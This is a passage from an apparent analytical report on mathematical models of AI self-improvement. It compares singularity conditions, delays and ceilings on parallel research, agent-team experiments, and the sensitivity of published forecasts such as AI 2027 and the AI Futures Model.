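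Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later showed that the total time stays finite even if speed doesn't double with each generation, as long as the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first. If it is only n times as fast, the durations follow the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, whose sum grows without limit.

If no cycle can take less than a month, the first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 46.5 months in total. The sixth would have taken three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later one. From then on, computing speed doubles every month, growing about 4,000-fold a year, so there is no singularity. The next table shows other minimum cycle times.

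| Shortest possible cycle | Computing speed after 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16 times the start | 64 times |
| 3 months | 32 times | 512 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | 260,000 times |
| 1 week | 256 times | about 10^18 times |
| none | infinite | (singularity at 4 years) |

The singularity occurs only if the minimum time per generation is exactly zero. The eventual rate of progress changes gradually with that minimum, but the differences in computing speed soon become large. Lowering the minimum from three months to one makes computing speed twice as high at year four and 512 times as high at year five.

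The table assumes that every cycle still doubles computing speed. If each cycle added a fixed amount instead, growth would eventually become linear. If each cycle brought a bigger percentage gain than the last, growth would stay superexponential without a singularity.

Ord considers a floor on generation time very likely. Some AI feedback loops take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, and improving training methods takes months. Redesigning the software around a finished model can take seconds, but that improves only a small part of the system, and the gains probably run out soon. Ord therefore suggests that growth begins as an exponential at human speed, accelerates as AI shortens the cycles, and becomes a much faster exponential once the cycles can't get any shorter. Eventually A approaches a ceiling and growth stops.

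Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose a company releases one model a year and A goes from 2 to 4, then 16, 256 and 65,536. The average doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5, halving each time, as in Solomonoff's series. But the company still releases only one model a year, so A is finite at every date. A chart of shrinking doubling times doesn't show whether generation times are shrinking too, which is one reason Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

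### Feedback that arrives late

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev, keeps time continuous but lets improvements help research only after a delay τ. When λ and β are constant, Burtsev's equation is equivalent to:

growth rate of A at time t = δ·C^λ·A(t−τ)^λ·A(t)^(−β)

The difficulty of new ideas depends on the current value of A, while the research workforce depends on the value of A a time τ earlier. The paper calls the difficulty exponent σ and the ratio of feedback to difficulty r. It also allows for some of each gain being lost before it reaches the next system, which lowers the effective λ and therefore r.

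Delay leaves the threshold at r = 1, as retraining did in Davidson's first analysis.

It does limit the speed. If a small extra improvement makes A 1% higher than it would otherwise have been, that lead can grow at most r-fold in each period of length τ, however productive research becomes. The table converts this limit into growth per year.

| r | Delay of a year | Six months | One month |
|---|---|---|---|
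| 1.1 | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 1.5 | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold | 130-fold |
| 2 | 2-fold | 4-fold | 4,096-fold |
| 3 | 3-fold | 9-fold | 530,000-fold |

These limits apply only while the lead is small. Spending more on research can bring a company closer to its limit, but only a shorter delay or a higher r can raise that limit. At r = 1.1, a six-month delay makes acceleration hard to distinguish from ordinary progress for several years.

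With a fixed delay, this equation has no singularity at any value of r, which agrees with Ord's result for fixed delays. When r is above one, the number of times A doubles in each period of length τ eventually grows by a factor of about r from one period to the next. This growth is still extremely fast, but its speed depends on the delay as much as on r.

Burtsev also simulates progress between two capability levels, labelled artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, with a delay of six months. The transition takes 72 years without feedback and 0.45 years with the strongest feedback in the paper. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths for illustration, because nobody has measured them, and also chose where to put the two levels.

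The 0.45-year transition is shorter than the delay, so all the AI assistance came from systems that existed before the transition began. A delay limits how often gains can build on one another, but a single round of feedback can still be very large.

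## Limits on parallel research and the power-law assumption

Almost all the models so far assume a power law, meaning that doubling research effort raises the pace of research by the same percentage whether a company goes from ten researchers to twenty or from a billion to two billion. We can't test this assumption by improving our estimates of λ and β, because every method of estimating them relies on it.

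Taken literally, a constant λ means that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast at any moment. If λ is 0.5 and a team doubles A every three months, a team about 170 million times as large would double it in ten minutes. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

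A second copy of a research result is worth almost nothing, whereas a company that doubles all its inputs can at least repeat the same production process. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Some experiments also have steps that must happen in order. More chips allow more training runs at once but don't make any single run finish sooner.

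Trying every possibility at once would not get around this. A model with ten trillion parameters of one bit each has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Trammell calculates that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a structure large enough just to store them all.

### A ceiling that rises with technology

Trammell's alternative is that useful research effort equals either the available labour or the amount that current tools can coordinate, whichever is smaller. Let P stand for this ceiling. The growth equation becomes:

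growth rate of A = δ·min(R, P)^λ·A^(−β)

Better technology, such as shared logs, simulators and software for coordinating AI agents, raises the ceiling by letting a project use more labour at once. Suppose that the ceiling, P, grows in proportion to A^ψ, while AI labour on a fixed stock of chips grows in proportion to A. If ψ is below one, labour eventually outgrows the ceiling, and the growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λψ−β). An explosion therefore requires ψ to exceed β/λ, which is 1/r.

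The table shows results for λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, so r is 2. At the starting pace, A would double in a month. The ceiling binds from the start whenever ψ is below one.

| ψ | What happens | Time to 1,000 times the starting A | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Explosion unchanged | 4.7 months | 5.8 months |
| 0.8 | Slower explosion | 6.2 months | 9.6 months |
| 0.6 | Slower explosion | 8.4 months | 29 months |
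| 0.5 | Steady exponential growth | 10 months | never |
| 0.4 | Growth slows | 12 months | never |
| 0 | Growth slows | 27 months | never |

Trammell distinguishes three cases, based on how fast the ceiling on parallel research rises. If it rises at least as fast as research labour, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than labour but fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

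The third case in the table is a knife-edge result because it needs ψ to be exactly 0.5. It is less fragile if something outside the loop, such as a steady trend towards faster chips, also raises the ceiling by a constant percentage each year. Growth then settles at a constant rate for any ψ below 0.5.

### What past growth rates can still show

Forethought and others infer the chance of an explosion from the historical ratio of software growth to growth in research effort. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer than the means of coordinating them. If so, the historical ratio measures r for a period when the ceiling on parallel research didn't matter.

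An r below one still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, because a ceiling can only reduce research effort. An r above one no longer guarantees an explosion. For one to occur, ψ would have to exceed 0.53 with the median r estimate for language models, 1.89, and 0.93 with the computer vision estimate, 1.07. When r is only slightly above one, an explosion is therefore possible only if coordination lags very little.

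However, the ceiling may start well above the available labour. AI researchers can share code, memories and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects that replacing people with AI could raise the ceiling a great deal at once. If the tools could absorb 100 times the starting labour and ψ were 0.4, the ceiling would not limit research until A had risen about 2,200-fold. The thousandfold gain in the example above would still take 4.7 months, but there would be no singularity.

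### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Researchers could see at what size extra agents start to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools move that point.

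*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment so far. It ran up to 100 agents for 12 hours on tasks that a program can score, including machine learning, mathematical proofs and code for AI chips. When the agents worked independently and only the best result counted, 20 agents achieved 60% to 94% of the gain from about 100 agents.

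Letting all the agents share a forum did not remove the limit. On the four tasks with very large teams, scores fell when a team grew from 64 agents to 100. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 on all four, by 8% to 30%. The ten teams also beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Agents in a team copied each other's best solutions, which helped small teams but could make a large one settle on a single approach too early. Appointing one agent as manager made teams worse, because the other agents had to wait for it.

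The drop at 100 agents is based on very few runs, and in the largest teams the forum's index listed only new and unread posts. A better index might have prevented the drop, which would fit Trammell's idea that the ceiling depends on tools.

Wang and colleagues also explain why independent attempts add so little. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of N attempts exceeds the average by roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations. The exact figures are 1.54 for 10 attempts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. No constant λ fits these figures. If progress is measured as the gain over an average attempt, λ falls from 0.21 between 10 and 100 attempts to 0.11 between 100 and 1,000.

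Collaboration does better, but the results are hard to convert into λ. On one chip-code task, single agents made a program 3.6 times as fast on average, and teams of ten made it 6.7 times as fast. Ten times the labour therefore produced about 1.5 times as many doublings in speed, which suggests a λ of roughly 0.17. The true value is probably higher, because the teams got further and so faced harder improvements. Trammell's test is meant to separate λ from β, but a fixed time limit doesn't do this completely unless the researchers also compare how quickly groups improve from the same starting point.

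In other experiments too, the way agents worked together mattered as much as their number. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested one to eight agents on machine-learning competitions. Eight agents that shared nothing levelled off at about the same score as one agent. With a shared pool of solutions, eight agents reached the 76th percentile of human competitors after 72 hours, compared with the 64th for one agent. Four agents did as well as eight.

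Hambardzumyan and colleagues closely fitted their results with a formula based on logarithms of the number of agents and of time. This isn't strong evidence against a power law, because their results are percentile ranks, which can't exceed 100, and they chose a formula that levels off. The parameter for the number of agents also carried over from one language model to a newer one. They think it describes how the agents are organised. If so, better models don't automatically raise the ceiling on parallel research.

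In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared results and had specialised roles produced chip code with 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than agents that worked independently. In *ENPIRE* (2026), adding more pairs of agents and robots sharply cut the time it took to find a reliable way to control the robots. In *ResearchGym* (2026), however, agents did worse when they could run several experiments at once, because they spent their time debugging coordination failures.

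*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that four parallel agents did better than one on three of four tasks. They brought no gain on the fourth, nanochat-autoresearch, which involves training a small language model and is the task closest to Trammell's proposal.

These experiments make it quite plausible that parallel research has a ceiling at any given moment. They don't measure ψ, which would require repeating them over several generations of AI, with each generation building the coordination tools for the next. They also involve at most 100 agents, whereas the forecasts involve millions.

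### Acceleration without a singularity

The exponent on A raises a similar problem. With a power law, growth that keeps accelerating always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that without the power-law assumption, growth can keep accelerating without reaching infinity at a finite date.

Suppose that dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function. Growth is superexponential if f(A)/A rises without limit. Whether there is a singularity depends on the total waiting time, which comes from the same sum as the waiting times in earlier tables, now extended from the starting level A₀ to infinity:

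∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

There is a singularity if this integral is finite. It is finite for f(A) = A^1.001 and for every higher power. But for

dA/dt = A·log A

the integral up to a given level is log(log A) plus a constant, which grows without limit. A therefore never becomes infinite, although its percentage growth rate keeps rising. The number of times A has doubled itself grows exponentially.

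Ord suggests that such a law could arise if AI researchers learn a little from each other, so that each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of their total number, A. Research output is then proportional to A·log A. Ord admits that the possibility is narrow, because even slight duplication of work or growing difficulty would eventually outweigh a logarithm and make growth slower than exponential. The range is much wider if generation time has a minimum, because acceleration then never produces a singularity.

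The next table compares a power law with a version of A·log A, where A is efficiency and M is A divided by its starting value. The growth rate of A is proportional to M^0.05 for the power law and to 1 + 0.05·ln M for the other version. In both cases, A would double in a month at the starting pace.

| Gain in A | Power law | Logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 8.4 months | 8.6 months |
| A million-fold | 14 months | 15 months |
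| A trillion-fold | 22 months | 25 months |
| 10^100-fold | 29 months | 73 months |
| Infinite | 29 months | never |

After a thousandfold gain, the growth rate is 41% above its starting level under the power law and 35% above under the logarithmic law. Few measurements of AI progress are precise enough to distinguish the two.

#### Why no finite record can settle the question

Better measurements wouldn't solve the problem, because the integral runs to infinity and whether it is finite depends entirely on how f behaves beyond the highest level of A that anyone has observed. Even a perfect record up to today would be consistent with a later singularity, steady exponential growth or a ceiling.

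Suppose a capability measure A grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continues, A grows approximately as e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months, and stays finite at every date. Someone who assumed a power law would instead expect a singularity.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* uses the same integral condition but gives a more optimistic account of how well it can be tested. It recommends tracking the percentage by which dA/dt rises for each 1% rise in capability and treating values above one as a warning of runaway growth. Ord accepts such measurements as limited evidence. The mathematical result behind the warning requires growth to stay above a suitable power law at every later capability level, but measurements cover only the levels already reached.

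In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's report on Anthropic as evidence that the company has passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as twice the earlier pace of progress. She adds in the subtitle that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". A doubled pace is equally consistent with compounding and with a one-off gain that leaves progress twice as fast from then on.

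### One record on several scales

Even whether A is accelerating depends on what A measures. In chess, for example, the Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, under which the odds that one player beats another equal the ratio of their strengths. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one.

The same progress in chess can be linear or exponential, depending on how it is measured. Suppose a program gains 50 Elo points every year. Its Elo rating rises linearly, but its strength rises exponentially, growing tenfold every eight years. If 100 points are worth one doubling of computing speed, as Erdil and colleagues assumed for Stockfish, progress measured in computing speed is also exponential but faster, with a 16-fold rise every eight years.

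Changing the scale of measurement doesn't change the date of an event, such as the year a program first beats the world champion. Changing from A to log A also doesn't remove a singularity, because log A becomes infinite at the same moment as A. Ord points out that people looking for a singularity therefore don't have to choose between a measure and its logarithm.

Growth that is superexponential on one scale may not be on another. In the example with rising monthly growth rates, A grows superexponentially, but log A grows only with the square of time. The percentage response of dA/dt also depends on the scale. For the chess program, it is zero in Elo, because progress doesn't depend on the level already reached, and one in strength. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* states that its version of this number is unaffected by any rescaling of individual test scores that preserves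 their order, but the chess example contradicts this.

In the feedback loop, A has to be measured in AI labour. An r estimated from benchmark scores or chess ratings therefore can't be compared with the threshold until someone converts the scores into labour.

#### Infinity on a limited measure

Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose an AI fails at 10% of a certain kind of task, or one in 10, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. It fails once in 20 tasks after five months and once in 100 after nine. After ten months it no longer fails, so the average number of tasks between failures is infinite. Over the same period, its success rate has risen in a straight line from 90% to 100%.

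Ord compares this to a black hole's event horizon. The first mathematical description of a black hole had a singularity at the horizon, but physicists later showed that this singularity came from the choice of coordinates.

METR's time horizon, discussed earlier as a measure of how much research AI can do, could behave the same way. If an AI could complete tasks like those in METR's test, however long, its time horizon would be infinite. It might still be worse than people at creative work or at learning from few examples, which the test doesn't cover. Another AI might do the same tasks with much less computing power.

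Unlimited efficiency wouldn't guarantee unlimited intelligence either. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can check. Ord doubts that current methods would succeed on all other problems, even with infinite computing power. If he is right, a singularity in A would mean that AI had become as good as possible at work a program can check, while its progress at other kinds of work had levelled off.

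### Power laws as approximations

Ord argues that a power-law model can be useful even if it holds only over a limited range. If AI improves by many orders of magnitude before it stops, a curve that reaches infinity in finite time may describe most of that improvement better than an exponential, even though it fails near the end. Any smooth growth law is also approximately a power law over a short enough range.

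The comparison with A·log A supports this defence for moderate gains, where the choice of law changed the time to a thousandfold gain by only a few days. The defence is weaker for parallel work, because a λ estimated from gradual hiring may not apply to the sudden jump in labour that automation could bring. That jump would come at the start of the process, so it would affect even short forecasts.

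### Better researchers instead of more

The other reply is that AI researchers will improve in quality as well as number. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds it implausible that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. Assuming that they can may also make a model too pessimistic. If the best AI researcher could find ideas that no number of people would find, a limit on how many researchers can work together would matter much less. Past data contain no researchers of that kind, so an estimate of r below one from those data couldn't rule out an explosion driven by such researchers.

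Defenders of headcount models can express an improvement in researchers' ability as an equivalent increase in their number. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a small step up in ability speeds up research by 41%, as much as doubling the staff would. Ten such steps then count as 1,024 times the staff and make research 32 times as fast. The calculation only requires each step to bring another 41%, so it can hold even if 1,024 times as many ordinary researchers couldn't achieve the same speedup.

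On this reading, a constant λ can be reasonable even if there is a ceiling on parallel work, because the extra "researchers" are mostly a way of counting talent. But a constant λ is then an assumption about the returns to ability far beyond the human range, where there are no data. Those returns might increase if each smarter system notices ideas that everyone before it missed, or diminish because even a brilliant researcher has to wait for an experiment to finish.

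Trammell accepts that quality could speed up research and mentions two further advantages of AI. AI researchers presumably won't leave to found competing companies, and developers might eventually make them more varied than human teams. At present they are much less varied, because copies of one model share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. More variety would directly raise the limit on parallel work, because researchers who think differently are less likely to repeat each other's experiments.

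## How published forecasts respond to changed parameters

A forecast that gives a date needs a value for every parameter and a shape for every curve, including those that no data can determine. The choice of curve shape can affect the forecast more than the parameter values do.

### A series that always ends

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supports it with a model that estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per engineer on 5% of its computing power.

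The simpler of their two methods extrapolates METR's time horizon, measured as the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The horizon starts at 15 minutes in March 2025. Lifland thinks a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten years on METR's tasks, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's central estimate is a month and a half. The horizon's first doubling takes 4.5 months. Lifland gives a 45% weight to doublings that all take equally long, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the last, and 10% to doublings that each take 10% more.

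When the doublings shrink, the total time is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter than the one before by a fraction d, the horizon becomes infinite after T/d months. This formula does not include the starting horizon or the required horizon. The table shows the effect of changing them, with a year taken as 2,000 working hours and any help from AI in research left out.

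| Each doubling takes | 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 15 minutes to 10 years | 15 nanoseconds to 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 29 months | 37 months | 44.8 months |
| The same time | 45 months | 73 months | 20 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 71 months | 168 months | about 530 years |

On the curve with shrinking doubling times, an AI whose starting horizon is 60 billion times shorter reaches the same level only eight months later. This curve follows the power law from the earlier sections, with the horizon's growth rate proportional to the horizon raised to the power 0.15. The forecast assumes that this exponent is positive, which has the same effect as assuming that r is above one.

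Any positive d produces a singularity, so the threshold is zero. The time to a ten-year horizon changes more gradually, from 68 months if d is 1% to 51 months at 5% and 28 months at 15%.

### The critique and the revisions

The computational physicist titotal derived the formula in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), writing α for d. The critique's main objection is that the model's structure is poorly justified and barely tested against data. One of its many other criticisms is that Lifland and Jurkovic fixed d at 10% in every simulation, although few inputs matter more. The *AI 2027* team also circulated a graph that put d at 15%, which Lifland confirmed was an illustration of the model and not its output.

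A Reddit user tested the full simulation by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still in the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035. The median moved because more than half the draws use one of the other two curves, where the starting point matters a great deal.

Lifland and Jurkovic had two main arguments that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. Going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks, and in METR's recent data the horizon doubled every 3.5 months, compared with every seven months over the whole period since 2019. titotal replies that long projects come with fewer tutorials and examples for an AI to learn from, and that a recent speed-up supports many accelerating curves equally well. To show this, titotal fitted two curves,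 each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The fits are almost indistinguishable, but by 2030 one curve gives an infinite horizon and the other gives a horizon of a few months.

The second method starts from the date when AI reaches a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve with a maximum of about 2.0, and reported that moving the maximum by 0.25 shifts the date by only about half a year. But titotal points out that with a maximum of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. The sensitivity test missed this threshold because it was outside the range tested. The omission didn't affect the forecast, because the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgement rather than dates from the fitted curve.

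Lifland answered for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*. They accepted several corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that the choice of curve was somewhat arbitrary, but found titotal's alternative less plausible than their own. They said that without built-in acceleration, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, but the probability would still be more than 10%. They also argued that forecasters have to include important factors even without good data on them. That is a fair defence of publishing the model, but the forecast date is still just as sensitive to the guesses.

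Lifland had already begun revising the model. In May 2025 his median moved from 2027 to 2029 with the first method and from 2028 to 2030 with the second. In December the team disclosed an error in the code that calculated how much AI speeds up research over time. In their example, AI halfway to the superhuman coder should have sped up research 1.87-fold, but the code gave 3.06. The error had made the median about nine months too early.

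### Research taste and the AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the earlier models in December 2025. With Lifland's median inputs, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Switching the old model to doublings of equal length would have moved the date only to September 2028, so the curve titotal criticized accounts for less than half of a change this large.

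The largest part of the delay, about two years, came from giving AI less influence on research before the superhuman coder arrives. The old model implied that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. In this report's notation, it set β to zero for the extra research, the assumption Jones rejected in Romer's growth model. AI Futures Project hadn't noticed it was making this assumption. Updated inputs for the horizon trend, slower growth in staff and computing power, and a limit from experiments each added about a year.

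The new model divides research effort into two factors:

R = research taste × experiment throughput

Research taste is the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. Throughput depends on coding labour and on computing power for experiments. Once AI does all the coding, further coding gains matter less and less because the company runs short of computing power, and better taste becomes the best remaining way to speed up research.

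Suppose taste is proportional to A^m. With throughput fixed and λ equal to one, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(m−β), so growth accelerates if m exceeds β. The project calls this a "taste-only singularity". The ratio m/β plays the same role as r in the basic loop.

The project reports its result as the ratio of each doubling time of research speed to the previous one. This ratio equals 2^(β/m − 1), so it can be converted to r. The *AI 2027* takeoff model had a ratio of about 0.7, equivalent to an r of about 2.1. The new median is 1.2, equivalent to an r of about 0.8. Two models from the same group, eight months apart, are therefore on opposite sides of the threshold.

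To reach the threshold from the new median, taste would have to improve about 26% faster as AI advances. Lifland's central value for this rate of improvement was 2.1 in December. In the 2026 update described below, the three forecasters used 2.3, about 2.7 and 3. If m is proportional to this rate and nothing else changes, the threshold is at about 2.65, so one forecaster's value is below it and two are above it, even though all three use the same model.

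If the value is below the threshold, progress in the model continues because computing power keeps growing, but a very fast transition to superintelligence is less likely.

#### Other ways to date the automated coder

The timing of full coding automation still depended on the horizon trend. When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating trend with an exponential one and kept every other input fixed, the date was delayed by five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent data brought it forward to 2030. Kokotajlo doubted that the other inputs should stay fixed, since someone who reads the trend differently may also require a different horizon for full automation.

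*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) therefore adds two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. One extrapolates company revenue, and the other coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

The simplest uplift version takes three inputs. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The table varies these inputs.

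| Change | Time to the automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 months |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 15 months |
| Uplift of 4 today | 13 months |
| Uplift of 4 today and doubling every 3.6 months | 10 months |
| Uplift of 1.04 today | 44 months |

No input here has a threshold. The required level hardly matters now, although it was the most obscure input in the horizon method. Today's uplift matters much more, and estimates of it vary widely. An Anthropic staff survey gave an average of 4, while a METR study gave figures as low as 1.04, though METR considered those figures too low.

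All three methods give similar dates, which AI Futures Project finds encouraging. This is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts, since the same people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views. The update also simulates the training run needed to turn better algorithms into a better model. Including this step makes the fastest takeoffs less likely, as in Davidson's work on retraining.

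### Forecasts that start from computing power

Epoch AI's GATE model starts instead from a comparison with the human brain, which it uses to estimate how much training AI needs to match people. It then estimates how much additional effective computing power AI needs to go from automating 20% of research tasks to automating all of them. Automation raises research input, which raises software efficiency, which helps AI automate the remaining tasks.

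AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median inputs give human-level AI in 2034. An older model of the same kind by Tom Davidson gave 2040 when it appeared, but the same equations give a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer figures for computing power and algorithmic progress. Neither model's creators present it as a good guide to what happens after full automation, so these dates are little evidence of whether progress would then accelerate.

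### A chain of elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues ask what would have to be true for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, without forecasting a date. Their condition multiplies three terms:

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to A) > 1

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. C stands for capability. In the basic feedback loop, the last two terms multiply to one, so the condition reduces to r > 1.

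To put numbers on the chain, they assume that software efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes r equal to one. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark scale discussed earlier, on which doubling A adds about 4.5 points. Acceleration then sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

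The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose benefit to engineers was unclear. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain is about 9% per point. The factors in the chain then multiply to 0.56, well below the threshold of one. The next table shows this product with other inputs.

| Change | Strength of the loop |
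|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Productivity has only doubled | 0.28 |
| Labour is a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate | 0.19 |
| Software efficiency grows tenfold a year | 1.18 |
| Tenfold efficiency growth, and productivity has only doubled | 0.59 |

Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates for the whole process of building a model, 3.5-fold and tenfold. Using the tenfold estimate raises the strength above the threshold and reverses the conclusion, while the 3.5-fold estimate gives a strength of only 0.64. However, they think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely an overestimate, and they note that labour is only part of research. Correcting for either would lower the strength, and both corrections are better supported than using the tenfold estimate. "Not yet self-sustaining" is therefore a reasonable but not secure reading of the data.

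In a note published by METR, two of the authors describe the calibration as "very loose". They are most uncertain about how much an increase in capability speeds up algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate part of this effect, which is to multiply the share of the research budget that a company spends on running AI researchers by a measure of how much a more capable AI is worth compared with more copies of the current one. Older studies put that measure between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach 15% per point, and at 0.15, even the whole budget would fall just short.

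Nobody outside the AI companies knows what fraction of their research computing is used to run internal coding models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its fraction had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not say how large the fraction had become.

#### What companies could disclose

Much of the paper lists data that AI companies could release. To estimate r, Cunningham and colleagues want the computing power used to train models since 2024, staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers, and total research spending with a price index suited to AI research. To estimate the uncertain link, they want spending on AI researchers, the share of technical advances that AI produces, and tests of AI on real training problems. They also want randomised trials that compare teams using more and less capable models. Existing productivity studies measure the benefit of having AI at all, but the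 chain depends on the benefit of one further improvement.

#### A chain whose links change

Cunningham and colleagues expect the links to change as AI improves. The productivity gain per point has probably been rising, which could later push the loop over the threshold. The gain could also fall. If training a model involves two steps that use equal computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, even if that step eventually needs no computing power. The loop could exceed one for a while and then drop below it, which they call a "growth spurt".

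METR has some evidence of links that weaken in this way. When AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, they quickly found cheap improvements but nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People continued to find improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

Acceleration might also be narrow. AI could get better and better at optimising algorithms, where a program can check the result, without improving as fast at most economically valuable work. The condition for algorithms would then hold while the economy barely changed.

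The calibration combines Anthropic's productivity with growth rates for the wider industry, so it is unclear whether it describes the company's loop or the industry's. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows why the difference matters with a hypothetical example of two companies. Each has a loop strength of 0.7 by itself, which is too low to sustain acceleration, and gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries through published work, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Together they have a strength of 1.1, which is high enough.

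### Moving one input or drawing them all

Most of the tables so far change one input at a time. This shows which inputs matter near a particular starting point, but the answer can change with the starting point. In Cunningham and colleagues' chain, tenfold efficiency growth crosses the threshold if productivity has risen fourfold, but not if it has only doubled. A single headline date is even less informative. The date from the six-year simulation discussed earlier does not show how sharply it depends on the difficulty of software research.

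Drawing all the inputs at random tests them in combination and lets the modeller work out how much of the variation each input causes, as Tadepalli did for the efficiency and capability ratios. But the modeller has to choose a range for every input and decide which inputs tend to be high or low together. *AI 2027*'s second method, for instance, set the correlation between the difficulties of its successive milestones at 0.7.

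Assumptions about how parameters are correlated can matter as much as their central estimates. Suppose the central estimate of loop strength is 0.56, and that r and the response of research effort to capability are each uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction (one standard deviation of a lognormal distribution). The loop strength exceeds one in 16% of draws if the two are independent, 22% if their correlation is 0.7, and 3% if it is −0.7.

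A negative correlation is quite plausible between r and how strongly research effort responds to AI capability. If AI already does more research than staff numbers suggest, then research effort has grown faster than the estimates assume, which lowers r, and effort also responds more strongly to capability. Davidson and Houlden's choice to draw r and p independently is a similar decision.

A share of draws is therefore a property of the model and its inputs. Sometimes it only repeats an input. In 45% of Lifland's draws for the first *AI 2027* method, each doubling takes less time than the last and the doublings converge on a finite end date, because Lifland gave that curve a weight of 45%. More simulations would bring the share closer to 45% but add no evidence that 45% is the right weight. The share is a probability of the real event only for someone who believes the equations are right,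 the ranges express their actual uncertainty, and nothing important is missing.

The AI Futures Project forecasters don't treat their model's output as their final forecast, and publish adjusted probabilities beside it. In December 2025, 38% of the draws with Lifland's inputs had a taste-only singularity. In 43%, AI went from full coding automation to superintelligence within three years. Lifland raised the latter figure to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip research, chip production and the wider economy. But he moved the median date for the automated coder later, from late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for data shortages and undiscovered mistakes.
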